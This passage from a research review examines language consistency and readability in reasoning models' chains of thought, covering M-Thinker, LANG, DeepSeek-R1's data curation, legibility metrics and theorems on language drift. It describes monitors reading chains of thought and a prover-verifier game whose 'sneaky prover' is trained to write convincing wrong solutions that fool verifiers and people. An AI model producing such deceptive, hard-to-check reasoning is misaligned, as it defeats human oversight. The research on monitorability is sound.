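| Portuguese | 66.8% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
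| French | 65.7% | 57.9% | 60.6% |
| Thai | 65.8% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| Japanese | 66.1% | 47.0% | 53.9% |
| Korean | 65.2% | 66.9% | 52.2% |

M-Thinker lost 2.4 points of accuracy in Portuguese, 5.2 in French, and between 11 and 13 in the other three languages. When the model reasoned in English, its accuracy was nearly the same for questions in all five languages, so most of these differences must come from how well it reasons in each language, not how well it understands the questions.

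Mistral's bonus made no such difference in Korean because the model never reasoned in Korean, and it kept its accuracy, as in the *R3S* experiment. The model may have produced too few Korean responses to reinforce. After the initial fine-tuning, only 0.6% of its responses to Korean problems were consistently in Korean, compared with 13.7% for Japanese and 30.6% for French.

The strict penalty can reinforce a rare Korean response much more strongly. Every English response scores −1, while a Korean one scores at least 0 even if its answer is wrong. A wrong Korean response among seven English ones therefore has an advantage of +2.65. Under Mistral's rule, a wrong Korean response scores far below a correct English one.

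The bonus also failed in the smaller model, but a lack of examples can't be the reason, because that model was consistent on about half of the French problems before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it was consistent on none. It probably did so much better in English that a bonus of 0.1 couldn't make up the difference.

M-Thinker's results in Chinese, which was not a training language, are closer to the case of stray mixing, because these models were already fairly good at reasoning in Chinese. With the correctness reward alone, 55.2% of the smaller model's responses to Chinese problems were consistent and its accuracy was 48.5%. With the strict penalty and the alignment reward, these figures were 91.9% and 49.2%, a large gain in consistency with no measurable loss of accuracy. The alignment reward may have hidden a small loss, and some of the inconsistent responses may have been entirely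 in English, but the results still differ sharply from those in Thai and Korean.

The larger model trained only for correctness reasoned in English about every problem, yet it scored 69.2% on English problems and averaged 65.9% on the five training languages. So a gap of about three points can arise without any change in the reasoning language, perhaps because the translations are imperfect or the model sometimes misunderstands the question. Part of Magistral's gap of 4.3 to 9.9 points probably has the same cause.

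### A stronger model, and a check by people

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a newer model already trained extensively for reasoning. Its original accuracy on the five languages was 77.5%, but none of its responses were language-consistent. After one round of M-Thinker, 99.7% were consistent and accuracy fell to 71.6%.

A prompting method did almost as well without any training. It started the model's thinking by restating the question in the user's language, and 96.4% of the responses were then language-consistent, with an accuracy of 71.4%. For this model, then, training made the language slightly more consistent but had little effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to translate the question into English, reason there and translate the answer back, and that making it reason in the user's language disrupted this process.

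The consistency scores somewhat overstate how well the models keep to one language. Human evaluators read responses to 20 questions in each of the ten languages and found code switches in 7% of the responses from the 7-billion-parameter M-Thinker and 29% of those from the smaller one. In Thai, the figures were 25% and 55%. *Think Natively* describes the smaller model's switching as minor, which seems to understate the problem, since the model mixes languages in more than half of its Thai responses. Some of the accuracy that M-Thinker recovered may have come from English or Chinese that the detector missed.

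### When the model rarely succeeds in the right language

A strict reward also makes it harder for a model to learn from hard questions. *LANG* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for a response with a correct answer, the right format and the right language, and 0 for any other. Suppose a model meets all three conditions on a Thai problem only 2% of the time. In about 85% of groups of eight responses, every response will then get 0, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

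Their method, also called LANG, gives the model part of a worked solution at first and gradually takes it away:

1. The researchers translated problems and R1's solutions to them into the training languages.
2. They added the beginning of a solution, in the language of the problem, to the prompt. The model had to continue from there.
3. They shortened this hint as training went on. At step $t$ of a schedule lasting $T$ steps, the fraction of the solution shown was

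$$p_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

4. They divided the languages into three groups according to how much text is available in each. Hints stopped for a group of languages once enough of its problems produced at least one response with a positive advantage.

The schedule starts with the whole solution, then shows about 85% of it after a quarter of the steps, half at the midpoint and 15% after three quarters. The hints last longer in languages the model struggles with.

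Fan, Li and colleagues tested the method on MMATH and on PolyMath, a benchmark with 18 languages that gives more weight to harder problems. They started from Qwen2.5 models that had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The table gives the share of responses that were both correct and in the right language:

| Model and test | Original | Correctness and format | Language reward added | M-Thinker | LANG |
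|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMATH | 5.6% | 7.3% | 16.8% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| 7B, MMATH | 6.0% | 3.3% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| 3B, PolyMath | 8.1% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| 7B, PolyMath | 12.7% | 12.3% | 13.9% | 12.0% | 15.6% |

On MMATH, most of the improvement came from the language reward. LANG's hints added 0.9 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger one. The paper reports a 24.1% improvement on MMATH, but that is a relative gain averaged over four models. The relative gains for these two were about 5% and 9%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved much more, with an average relative gain of 41.1% over the two benchmarks.

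In the 7-billion-parameter model, LANG's hints raised the MMATH score in Thai from 23.6% with the language reward alone to 28.5%. In Chinese, the score fell from 24.7% to 22.5%, perhaps because the model needed less help there. Keeping the full hints throughout training reduced the model's average from 28.6% to 10.1%, because the model came to depend on help that was missing at test time.

M-Thinker did worse than the simple language reward in all four comparisons, which gives reason to doubt that its alignment reward is generally useful. But the result may be specific to models with little prior training in long reasoning, or to how Fan, Li and colleagues reproduced the method.

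These combined scores count a correct answer in the wrong language as a failure, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost to the language reward. They do show that a model can be trained for consistency without becoming less accurate than it was before training. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 23.8% of the MMATH problems correctly in any language before training, and 28.6% correctly in the right language after LANG. Training for correctness alone might have raised accuracy further, as it did in the M-Thinker experiments.

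The language reward may also help outside mathematics. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test covering many subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% before training. Training on mathematics without a language reward reduced this to 21.0%, while training with the reward raised it to 39.9%. The researchers don't explain the drop without the reward, but a model that drifts into English might get more answers wrong or state them in a form the grading program doesn't recognise. On XWinograd, however, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to, the language reward lowered the score from 65.7% to 62.2%.

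### The main comparisons

The table compares each M-Thinker model with a copy trained only for correctness, and gives averages for the five training languages. It compares LANG with an ordinary language reward.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Change in consistency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Distill 7B | Language reward | Stable instead of declining | Mathematics comparable, programming slightly lower |
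| *Magistral* | Magistral Medium | Language bonus of 0.1 | Little switching left, no figures | "Maintained", no figures |
| Qi and colleagues | R1-Distill 32B, AIME | Opening sentence in the requested language | 46.3% to 97.9% | 25.5% to 17.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | Opening sentence in the requested language | 32.9% to 95.8% | 44.8% to 29.6% |
| *Think Natively* | R1-Distill 1.5B | Strict language penalty | 0% to 99.2% | 50.0% to 31.7% |
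| *Think Natively* | R1-Distill 7B | Strict language penalty | 0% to 99.3% | 65.9% to 55.6% |
| *Think Natively* | R1-Distill 7B | Penalty and alignment, two rounds | 0% to 98.3% | 65.9% to 63.7% |
| *Think Natively* | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Penalty and alignment, one round | 0% to 99.7% | 77.0% to 71.6% |
| Fan, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMATH | Hints added to a language reward | Nearly perfect with hints | Correct and in the right language: 26.3% to 28.6% |

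## Readability beyond the choice of language

A chain of thought can stay in English, sit inside the right tags and still be hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller reprint a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning from an evaluation by the research group METR. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and then moves on to the final code. One of the small models they trained made a milder mistake on a problem in which a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. The model wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", though the problem never gives the dog's price, and still reached the right answer. Neither a format reward nor a language-consistency reward would penalize either passage.

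People and automatic monitors read chains of thought to catch mistakes and to learn what a model is trying to do. They can't do either if the text makes no sense to them.

Sullivan and Koller also describe a 2025 paper by Jose, who found that leading reasoning models sometimes write apparently meaningless passages inside otherwise valid reasoning. Performance dropped considerably without these passages, so they may help the model. But some of the drop could occur because deleting text makes a model continue from a context it would not have produced, which is also a problem with constrained decoding.

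### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek mostly relied on its choice of training examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the cold-start data began as R1-Zero's own reasoning:

1. DeepSeek sampled several chains of thought for each of several thousand problems. It kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages.
2. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
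3. A language model rewrote more of it, with the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results.
4. DeepSeek-V3 refined the reasoning and the summaries. A separate prompt asked for a short solution with the key steps instead of R1-Zero's bare answers, and forbade any step that was not in the original reasoning.

The rewriting changed the text's voice as well as its clarity. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose this voice to engage users. The friendly tone makes the reasoning more pleasant to read but no easier to check, and DeepSeek warns that the voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

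When collecting the 600,000 reasoning samples for the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek found the output still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so it filtered the samples again, discarding chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. For requests that did not need much reasoning, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting.

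The helpfulness reward, used in the last round of reinforcement learning, did bear on clarity. To build it, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses to the same request and judge which was more helpful, relevant and concise, with "concise" defined as clear and not verbose. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average difference in score was greater than 1. DeepSeek then trained a reward model on 66,000 such pairs, matching the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

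This reward applied only to the final summary because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward covered the whole response, but it was based on whether the content was dangerous or biased. So apart from the rewards for using the tags and for the share of words in the target language, no reward in R1's training depended on whether a person could follow the chain of thought.

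The effect on performance was mixed:

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, user preference | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, user preference | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

R1 recovered its early loss on AIME, but not on GPQA or CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools. On CNMO it finished 9.3 points below R1-Zero. The cold-start data raised the LiveCodeBench score immediately. Scores on two other programming tests, SWE-Bench Verified and Aider-Polyglot, fell at first but ended above R1-Zero's. The losses in the last two rows cannot be attributed to readability, because the fine-tuning data changed many things at once. The first two rows measure whether users would like the response,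 so they do not establish that the reasoning became clearer.

### Rewards that score clarity

The best-known attempt to reward clarity directly is from 2024. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. Their method has three parts, which they trained in turn over several rounds:

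- The verifier is a small model that reads a solution and predicts whether it is correct.
- The helpful prover earns its reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- The sneaky prover earns its reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover might learn to write whatever the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover writes convincing wrong solutions, and the verifier learns to reject them. A correct solution then has to differ from a convincing wrong one in some way that a small model can detect.

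During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People checking solutions under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. This is good evidence that text a small model can check is also easier for people to check, though it is a little worrying that the same training produced a model that is better at misleading people.

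The model trained this way reached 60% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. The 20-point difference is about as large as the loss when a strict language penalty made M-Thinker's smaller model stop reasoning in English.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids the legibility tax by training separate models for correctness and checkability. The researchers first train a solver for correctness alone. They then freeze it and train a second model, the translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. They prove that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly the translators that are both faithful to the solver and checkable. In their experiments, training was stable and accuracy did not fall.

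This solution works well for readers who want to check an answer. It is less helpful for those who want to know how the solver reached it, because the translation is a new text written afterwards for the reader. The solver could find the answer by a lucky guess, and the translator could then supply a sound argument for it. R1's summaries have the same limitation, even though DeepSeek's prompt for the cold-start summaries included an instruction to add nothing new.

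### Four ways to measure legibility

Legibility is how well a reader can follow a chain of thought, so any measurement of it depends on the reader and the reader's task.

| Study | Reader | Task | What could raise the score without clearer writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | A small model, and people with limited time | Decide whether a solution is correct | A persuasive style |
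| Tang and colleagues | A judge model | Pick the clearer of two chains of thought | Headings and other visible structure |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Two small models | Finish a problem from part of the reasoning | Reaching the answer early, then rechecking it |
| Sullivan and Koller | Three small models | Guess the answer from part of the reasoning, without the question | The same |

Tang and colleagues compared their trillion-parameter model with four others on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. For each problem, the judge model received two chains of thought in random order and chose the more comprehensible one or declared a tie. Its instructions were to consider whether each step follows from the one before, whether the text explains why each result holds, and whether it is free of invented or unsupported claims. The judge also had to assume a mathematically literate reader and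 ignore both length and whether the final answer was right.

The trillion-parameter model won all four comparisons, perhaps partly because of its layout. It gives its numbered steps titles, and the instructions also mention being "better structured". One of its solutions that Tang and colleagues display is clearly laid out in six titled steps, but the fourth step says that direct enumeration gives 1,107 cases of a certain kind without showing the enumeration. The number is right, but a reader who wants to confirm it has to do the enumeration themselves.

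Other passages from the same training are untidy but easy to understand. After failing to make sense of a question about vector fields, the model wrote "I'll wing it and go with 2". A judge looking for logical coherence would presumably mark this down, but for someone checking the model it is one of the most useful sentences in the response, because it shows that the answer was a guess.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether weaker models could learn from the reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B scored 78.4 after fine-tuning on 100,000 of their samples, compared with 72.6 for the version DeepSeek trained on 800,000 samples from R1's pipeline. Clear writing could explain the higher score, but so could better mathematics, since the trillion-parameter model was considerably stronger than R1.

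Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave the reader something to do. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from law school admission tests. Two small models, with 3.8 billion and about one billion parameters, then saw the question and the first part of a chain of thought and had to finish it. The test used only problems that all the large models had solved. If $\mu(x)$ is the small models' accuracy after seeing the first $x$ percent of the steps, and $X$ is the set of percentages tested, the main score is the average:

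$$\text{first-order transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

A second score measures how evenly the useful information is spread. For each chain of thought, the researchers recorded the point at which a small model first succeeded, then calculated the entropy of these points across all chains. The score is low if success always comes at the same stage, such as the end.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank, first-order transfer | Rank, even spread | Rank, fewest tokens |
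|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The paper's abstract states that the highest-performing models ranked lowest. That roughly fits the two most accurate models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which came 11th and 9th out of 12. But the next two in accuracy, Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, came first and third. Over all the models and subjects, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was a weak −0.39. Language rewards don't seem to explain the rankings either. DeepSeek and Mistral both use them, yet R1 came third and Magistral Small last.

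Length matters more, as longer chains of thought had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. The scoring method may partly explain this. Suppose a model finds the answer a fifth of the way through its chain of thought and spends the rest checking it. A small model can then succeed from the 20% mark onwards, and the score is about 0.82. A model that builds its argument carefully and reaches the answer at the 90% mark scores about 0.12, even if every sentence is clearer.

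When Roytburg and colleagues counted only the text before the correct answer first appeared, the ranking of models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the original. When they adjusted for length, the correlation was 0.73. So the score does measure something besides repetition, though with a correlation of 0.73, individual models could still change rank considerably.

In mathematics, a model's transfer utility also predicted how well a weak monitor could spot its wrong solutions. The higher the score, the more often the monitor was right when it flagged a solution as wrong, with rank correlations of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. For example, the monitor's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed errors, was 0.470 on GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors, compared with 0.846 on R1's. In science, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length,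 probably because a small model can't verify a fact about chemistry by reading an argument, however well written. Each of these correlations rests on about a dozen models, and nobody has yet trained a model to have higher transfer utility to see whether monitoring improves.

Ordinary reward models do not seem to favour legible reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues scored the chains of thought with two reward models trained on people's preferences and one trained to judge individual steps of mathematics. Among solutions to the 1,761 problems that all 12 models solved, the scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility. Adding one of these reward models to a training recipe would therefore probably not produce reasoning that a weaker model can use.

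### Language drift as a distance from human writing

Sullivan and Koller ask a more general question, which is whether reinforcement learning with a correctness reward must lead a model away from human language. They treat a model $\pi$ as a probability distribution over pairs of a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$, given a problem $x$. They compare it with $P$, the distribution of what people would write, and define language drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

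$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

The drift is zero if the model produces each text exactly as often as people do, and very large if it almost never produces something that people do write. Nobody can calculate $P$, but the theorems only require that it exists and gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

The first theorem is that RLVR puts no limit on drift. Sullivan and Koller define a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. Write $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_n$ for such a sequence:

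$$\sup_{\pi_0,\dots,\pi_n} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty$$

The proof takes the starting model and mixes in an increasing share of a model that always writes the least human chain of thought possible and then the most likely answer. The reward never falls, because it depends only on the answer, while the drift grows without limit.

The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning does have a limit. For any set of worked examples and any starting model, there is a finite number $\gamma$ such that

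$$\sup_{\pi_0,\dots,\pi_n} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) \le \gamma$$

Here a training run is any sequence of models that never gets worse at predicting the examples. A model that stopped producing the kind of text in the examples would predict them badly, so training can't move it arbitrarily far from that text. The limit could still be enormous, since it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the examples.

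These theorems are about what training allows, and Sullivan and Koller note that RLVR need not cause drift. They cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Adding a language reward would not restore a limit on drift, because the proof of the first theorem still works if the strange chain of thought consists entirely of English words.

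Under this definition, drift is a poor guide to readability, whether it is high or low. A model that always gives the same clear solution to a problem has infinite drift, because it never writes the other things that people write. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

### Where drift appeared in small models

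Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift happens when a model has to learn something new. If the base model can already solve a task, training only has to bring out that ability, and the model's language can stay the same. If it can't, the model has to discover new behaviour, and its way of writing may change too.

They tested this with the three base models they had trained on GSM8K, both with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning. Each combination of model and training method had five runs, for 30 in all. Because the drift can't be calculated, they measured legibility instead. They gave three small models between 0% and 90% of a chain of thought, without the question, and had them predict the answer it was leading to. A prediction counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

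The table gives the legibility of the RLVR models minus that of the fine-tuned models, summarized over all reading points. Negative numbers mean RLVR produced less legible reasoning. The matched-accuracy columns compare versions of the models that solved about the same share of problems.

| Model | Outside readers, best versions | Outside readers, matched accuracy | Readers from the other runs, best versions | Readers from the other runs, matched accuracy |
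|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The result fits the hypothesis. RLVR made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than fine-tuning did, but made no difference for Qwen, whose gain came largely from learning to stop. In the last two columns, the readers were models of the same type, trained the same way with different random seeds. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse at following one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned ones were, which suggests that the models developed different habits in each run. If that holds for larger models, a second model trained the same way might be a poor monitor.

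This is thin evidence for a general rule, though. Only one of the three models did not drift, and it differs from the other two in more than whether the task was new to it. The comparison is also between RLVR and fine-tuning, rather than between a trained model and its base model. The fine-tuned models learned from clear solutions written for the dataset, so fine-tuning may have improved legibility while RLVR left it unchanged. A chain of thought that reaches its answer later will also score lower, even if it is just as clear.

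The examples in the paper are mild. In one, a Llama model calculates how many DVDs some customers bought but calls the result a number of customers. In another, it writes "2 − 25 = 23", with the numbers in the wrong order. A patient reader can still work out what happened. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their small models never became as illegible as the fragment from GPT-5.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

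The third theorem has the most serious implication. Let $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ be a model's expected reward. For every limit on drift $\epsilon \ge 0$, there is a looser limit $\delta > \epsilon$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} \mathcal{R}(\pi) \; > \; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance on the hardest tasks. In their proof, the model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely answer, so every other answer has a probability of zero. People sometimes give those other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift can therefore get a higher reward by moving slightly towards this one.

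Nothing in this argument involves the chain of thought. The divergence splits into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D\big(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,D\big(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that people get a problem right 90% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, whatever reasoning they wrote down. A model writes exactly the same plain English as they do, so the first part is zero, but it gets the answer right more often:

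| Model's accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

By this measure, the model in the fourth row has drifted further from human language than the model that writes gibberish half the time. The theorem would be false if the definition covered only the chain of thought, because a model could then reason exactly as people do and still always give the best answer.

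Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection, arguing that changing the answers while keeping the reasoning the same is still language drift. On problems that people usually get wrong, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model wrote the same reasoning but gave right answers, its words would mean something different from what they mean to people, and would mislead readers.

That point is fair for such a model, which would be hard to monitor. But a model could also write a correct argument in ordinary English, the kind a person would write after solving the problem. Anyone who knows the subject could follow this argument, yet it also counts as drift because people seldom write it. Under this definition, a model departs from human language simply by being right more often than people are. The theorem therefore proves that a model can't earn the highest reward while making human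 mistakes at the human rate. It doesn't settle whether a model can earn that reward and remain readable.

The theorem also doesn't determine how much reward is at stake. In the table, raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.9999%, a gain of less than a tenth of a point, nearly triples the drift. Sullivan and Koller say the size of the trade-off probably depends on the task, and that a small amount of drift may often be enough in practice.

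They have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment, though they plan to. They cite DeepSeek's slight loss of performance with a language-consistency reward as a result the theorem might explain. But they doubt that language mixing counts as drift in their sense, because bilingual people mix languages all the time. If language mixing isn't drift, DeepSeek's result has little bearing on the theorem.

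The legibility tax reported in 2024 is more relevant, because there a reward for checkable solutions came with a large loss of accuracy. A direct test would train copies of one model on problems new to it, each copy with a greater weight on a legibility reward than the last, and have both people and models try to follow the reasoning. If accuracy fell steadily as the reasoning became clearer, that would give Sullivan and Koller's conclusion the support their proof doesn't provide.
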